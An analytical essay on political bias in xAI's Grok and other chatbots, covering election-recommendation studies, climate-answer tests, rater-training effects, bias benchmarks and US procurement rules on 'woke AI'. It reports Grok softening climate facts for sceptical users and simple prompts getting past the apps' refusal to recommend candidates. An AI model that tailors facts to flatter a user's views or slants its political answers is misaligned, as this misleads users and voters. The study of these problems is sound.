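In November 2025 the complaints again came from the right. PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, reported on a screenshot in which Grok, given a sample ballot from Virginia, recommended every Democrat on it. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked Grok about six races in New York City, and Grok picked the Democrat in each, including Zohran Mamdani for mayor. These were individual queries by people looking for bias, so they can't show how often Grok did this.

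A much larger test a year later found the reverse. Before the November 2026 midterms, a team led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom they preferred in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. The team, which published the results under the name Convovo, used the API, let both models search the web and told them to name one candidate. *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that among answers naming a candidate of either main party, Grok chose the Republican in 92% and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

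People using the ordinary apps would rarely see such answers, because both apps declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI said that the test did not reflect normal use. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced similar recommendations, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The test also forced a choice, so a model that rates the Republican slightly higher in every race will name the Republican every time. The 92% therefore measures how consistent Grok's preference was, not how strong.

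The web searches are further evidence about the cause. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It tended to look up immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

The team repeated the question for 30 races with web search off, giving the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, chose a Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in three. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was largely "in the weights", whereas Grok's depended mostly on what it searched for and which sources it found.

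A study of Japan's February 2026 election also found that models' sources affect their answers. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI profiles of invented voters with 25 different sets of policy views, and collected 36,300 responses. All five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes this result to which sources the models could reach.

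Parikh separates weights from searches a little too sharply, because training also affects what a model searches for and which pages it relies on. Tutors who preferred answers that cited X could have trained Grok to search there. xAI may also have given Grok instructions about sources. Convovo found that every request to Grok through the API included about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of text, that the team could not read or remove. Parikh suspects these are hidden instructions, but nobody outside xAI knows what the text contains or whether it affects the answers.

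### The claim to truth

Musk had also promised a truth-seeking chatbot. In May 2026 Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers, published results for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% includes accurate answers with a slant or a poor source, so Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, by one of Forum AI's experts, overstates the result with its headline that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time". These figures pool the four chatbots, so they don't show whether Grok was more truthful than the others.

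Timoneda tested Grok on climate change, using a scale on which 10 stands for the scientific consensus. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user but only 6.78 when the user was strongly sceptical. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers answers that differed by less than 0.2 points. Grok evidently could give the right answer but did not give it to some of the people who disagreed with it, which is a more serious problem for Musk's claim than any score on a political quiz.

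### Could the ratings be the cause?

The tutors' ratings could explain part of Grok's behaviour towards different users. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and Timoneda describes how models trained on such preferences learn to agree with whoever is asking. That would explain why Grok 3 accommodated both sides on abortion, but not why Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. To produce that result, the raters would have had to reward agreement with conservatives more than agreement with liberals, or xAI would have had to add something else, such as example answers or hidden instructions. Timoneda says the data cannot show why the behaviour changed or whether xAI intended it.

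The layoffs of September 2025 also changed the tutor workforce between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Even if ratings caused the difference between the two models, those ratings may have come from different people, working under different rules from those in the onboarding document.

The Times's 2025 test of the business version and Convovo's test of 30 races without web search come close to showing how the trained model answers without much influence from prompts or searches. Grok did not lean right in either. If xAI had used the ratings to build what one worker called a "MAGA version of ChatGPT", some sign of that should have appeared in these tests, unless the ratings had little effect on training.

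If the tutors' ratings did what xAI said they were for, they would have corrected a left-leaning model without making it lean right. The resulting model would sit nearer the centre than its rivals, as Grok 3 did in Rozado's tests, or decline to choose between candidates. Changes to Grok's training text or example answers could have produced much the same result even if the ratings had no effect. Only xAI can tell these possibilities apart, because doing so requires comparing the same model before and after training on the tutors' ratings.

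## The dispute over developers setting a chatbot's politics, 2025–2026

xAI was trying to steer Grok's answers, whatever actually moved them, and people disagree about whether a developer should do that and in which direction. The dispute matters more if chatbots can change how people vote. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, an experiment that Timoneda cites. About two months before the 2024 election, some 2,300 Americans each talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. A slight lean in an ordinary answer probably has less effect than a chatbot instructed to persuade. Schaul reports that few Americans use AI directly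 to understand politics, though nearly half occasionally use it for news.

### Correcting the lean of other chatbots

Since 2023, Musk has held that the internet and rival chatbots lean left, so pushing Grok the other way restores the balance. The premise that they lean left has good support. Harrison (2025), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed chatbots' political answers to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans, and that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias. If only Republicans had seen it, their own politics might have explained the result.

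Vice President JD Vance took up the argument on 1 December 2026, in a speech in Alabama after the Republicans' heavy losses in the midterms. He said that, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", the creators of nearly every powerful model are "extremely progressive in their politics". Without accountability, they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat, and every response", according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). As an example, he said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. That example, if accurate, concerns a programming task and shows little about how Claude answers political questions.

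Vance also assumed that developers' beliefs end up in their chatbots, which is less certain than the chatbots' political lean. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its chatbot Arya with "conservative principles". Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots in Brookings' quizzes, but in the Post's test of short written answers it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. A developer can evidently want a conservative chatbot and only partly get one, so a chatbot's left-leaning answers don't prove that its developer wanted them.

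Molloy (2026) replied in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance had made an exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it". This is a fair criticism of Vance, given how xAI's system prompts changed Grok in 2025. But it doesn't address the complaint about the other chatbots, which could lean left even if Musk is the worst offender.

### Following the electorate

Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who wanted a slight bias towards Trump, suggested to Wired in February 2025 that election results could serve as the standard. This would let voters set the target instead of a company, and anyone could look it up. But Trump had won the popular vote by only about 1.5 percentage points, and the same rule would have required xAI to turn Grok towards the Democrats after the 2026 midterms. A vote for a candidate also reveals little about the voter's views on particular issues.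 According to Gallup polls that Schaul cites, most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, whichever party held the presidency.

In the Dartmouth and Stanford survey, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views, according to Andrew Hall, one of the researchers. Harrison adds that many models can take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and that more users trust the result. A developer who wanted to follow the electorate would therefore have good reason to keep its chatbot politically neutral.

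### "Non-woke" or truthful

Lee (2025), in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*, argued that there was no political lean to correct. He wrote that a model trained on credible climate research will call climate change real and urgent, and that xAI can only prevent this by limiting what Grok knows or distorting how it interprets the evidence. In May 2025 Grok's system prompt described it as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. When a user asked how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust, Grok answered about 6 million but said it was sceptical of such numbers. xAI blamed a programming error, but Lee thought Grok had followed its instructions.

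Timoneda's finding that Grok 4.3 softened its answers on climate change for sceptics further supports Lee. He is right that a developer can't satisfy everyone on factual questions and remain truthful. But his list of truths mixes facts with policy. He includes the benefits of diversity programmes alongside the effectiveness of vaccines, and he expects climate research to lead to proposals like those in the Green New Deal, a programme of the American left. Research can show that emissions warm the planet, but choosing between a carbon tax, nuclear power and public works also depends on what people value. Hall told the Post, "You have to take the facts, and then you have to add your values." In the Post's test, OpenAI's model endorsed single-payer health care and the abolition of the electoral college, when it could have given the arguments on both sides without saying anything false.

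Lee also thought Google's problem with Gemini was different in kind, because Google could fix it with better and more diverse data, while Grok would have to "feign ignorance". That seems too generous to Google, whose own adjustment had produced the historically inaccurate Black German soldiers.

### Values in every guideline

Snoswell, writing in July 2025 after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, saw the fault as denying that a chatbot has values. He argued that every major system reflects its creator's worldview, such as corporate caution in Microsoft's Copilot or a focus on safety in Claude. He thought Musk was more honest than his competitors because Musk's public statements make his influence on Grok visible, but also more deceptive because he claims objectivity while building in his own views.

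Rating guidelines are not necessarily equally slanted, even though it is hard to see how anyone could write one without values. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave only the left's arguments far more often than Gemini did, and that difference matters to users even if neither company has reached neutrality. Musk's kind of honesty helps only users who know his opinions. Someone who has never read his posts and asks Grok about a tax bill gets the same answer without the warning.

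### Turning neutrality into a test

Jillian Fisher and co-authors made a more constructive version of the argument in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025). According to Brookings's summary, they consider neutrality impossible because training data contains biases, users bring political signals of their own, and a moderate position is still a political position. A developer can, however, come closer to neutrality by having the model decline political questions, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label biased answers as biased.

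Somebody still has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. When the Post asked chatbots whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini gave both sides and was the only model to offer an argument for conquest. Gemini did best by a strict rule of balance, though many people would think the question doesn't deserve a balanced answer.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one way to measure such things. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, the charged liberal version complains of "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one says the country "is being invaded". The slant of the question shouldn't change how fairly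 the chatbot covers the topic. GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst average for an older model was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias, but that figure is less reassuring because most conversations aren't about politics. OpenAI published no score for Grok and left web search out of the test. In Convovo's election study, Grok showed a preference for Republicans only when it could search the web.

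Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested Grok with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair set the same kind of task from opposite sides, such as an essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. The paper defined an even-handed model as one that helps both sides with similar depth and equally strong evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

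| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic regarded the top four as about equal. Grok also refused almost nothing. This is a good result for xAI but a narrow one, because a chatbot that writes equally good essays for both sides can still recommend the Republican whenever someone asks it to choose. Anthropic also ran Grok 4 with xAI's system prompt, so the score can't be credited to the tutors.

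The same test also measured how often a model acknowledged opposing views, including with words such as "however" and "although". Grok did so in 34% of its responses and Claude Opus 4.1 in 46%. xAI had called "however" the key indicator of what was wrong with Grok's answer about racism. The two companies were judging different tasks, but the same word can evidently raise a model's score under one definition of fairness and lower it under another. Evaluators also differ on refusals. Fisher and co-authors accept them as a way to approximate neutrality, while OpenAI and Anthropic count many of them against a model.

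Brookings objects that outsiders can't tell how the two companies developed these tests, whether anyone has audited them, or whether a developer could game them. The objection is stronger against OpenAI, which gave no way to reproduce its results. Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions, and its own models did not come first. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But if most chatbots lean left, two of them could give the same grade because both miss the same slant. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

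### The order against "woke AI"

The US government adopted its own definition on 23 July 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order covers only models that federal agencies buy, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate the private market. It requires "truth-seeking", which means models must be truthful when users seek facts or analysis, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires "ideological neutrality", which means models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

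Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor can satisfy this part by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Political leanings are therefore more acceptable under the order if they are disclosed, which is close to what Snoswell wanted. The order's examples of bias are less even-handed, since they include unconscious bias, "transgenderism" and systemic racism but no right-wing dogma.

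The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which implements the order, dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the second requirement. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary card about the model, resources for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about system prompts, bias tests and training steps that affect accuracy. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts.

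Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Energy issued instructions in May 2026. In June, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause barring vendors from embedding ideological judgments through fine-tuning, system prompts or the choice of training data, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The ban would plausibly have covered tutors' ratings. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the draft.

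In the version it issued in the autumn, the GSA mostly dropped the neutrality language and asked for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The Pentagon kept the original language. In its memo of 20 October, it called compliance mandatory and supplied contract templates that its branches can adapt, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

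### xAI's examples under the two requirements

The order came after xAI's training document and doesn't govern what a company tells its tutors. Judged by the order's standard, xAI's verdicts have mixed results. Two easily meet it. The answer on the one-drop rule was historically accurate, and one of the order's complaints is about a chatbot that wouldn't misgender someone to stop a nuclear apocalypse, a variant of xAI's trick question. xAI's verdict on the border crisis also meets the standard, but the reasoning behind it is too loaded to do so.

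The Disney example counts against xAI because the user had asked for Grok's opinion, and the order allows judgments that a user prompts. Grok's mild approval of diversity would probably have been acceptable, unless an official treated it as dogma because it concerned DEI.

In the racism example, the order's two requirements are hard to reconcile. Truth-seeking means acknowledging that people define racism differently, and a "hard yes" leaves that out. But the order lists systemic racism among the concepts that make a model ideological, so Grok's second paragraph, which xAI also disliked, would have been suspect. An official who read the order closely could defend either verdict.

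If xAI's grades did train a political judgment into Grok, that judgment was intentional, and users couldn't read the guidelines behind it. If xAI had published the guidelines, it could have argued that the exception for accessible judgments applied.

### What developers publish, and who does the rating

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which it promised to do in May 2025 after the "white genocide" incident. Anthropic publishes Claude's, and OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public too. These documents reveal what a company wants, but a tutor needs more detailed instructions, and the public knows xAI's only through a leak. Anthropic has come closer to publishing that kind of rule. It released examples of the "character traits" it rewards in training, such as answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. But it chose which examples to release,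 and a trait is much less specific than a graded answer.

Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that companies should make their current values clear so that people know what kind of product they are using. For ratings, that would mean disclosing the guideline, some graded examples from both sides, and the political makeup of the raters.

Brookings proposes changing that makeup by recruiting annotators with different political views. A mixed team could favor balanced answers even if raters on each side slightly prefer answers that argue only their own case. Suppose raters choose their own side's answer over a balanced one 55% of the time, but choose the balanced answer over the other side's 80% of the time. A team of only left-wing raters then rewards the left-wing answer. In an evenly mixed team, the balanced answer beats the left-wing one 62.5% of the time,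 the average of 45% and 80%, and beats the right-wing one equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the balanced answer a score about 0.51 higher than either one-sided answer.

The Dartmouth and Stanford survey found that people prefer neutral answers to ones that favour their own side. If that holds for raters, even a one-sided team would reward balance, and mixing political views on the team would matter less. Timoneda's account of how chatbots learn to flatter assumes instead that raters favour answers they agree with. People may be fairer when a survey asks them to look for slant than when they rate answers all day.

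A politically mixed team of tutors doesn't help with questions of fact. Whether vaccines cause autism wouldn't become an open question if half the tutors believed they did. A mixed team also can't do much when a guideline dictates the rating, because tutors of any party who follow an instruction to reward a "hard yes" will produce the same ratings. The mix could matter a good deal where the guideline leaves room for judgment. One worker thought xAI's training process filtered out left-leaning tutors, and if the worker was right, the company was making its team less mixed.
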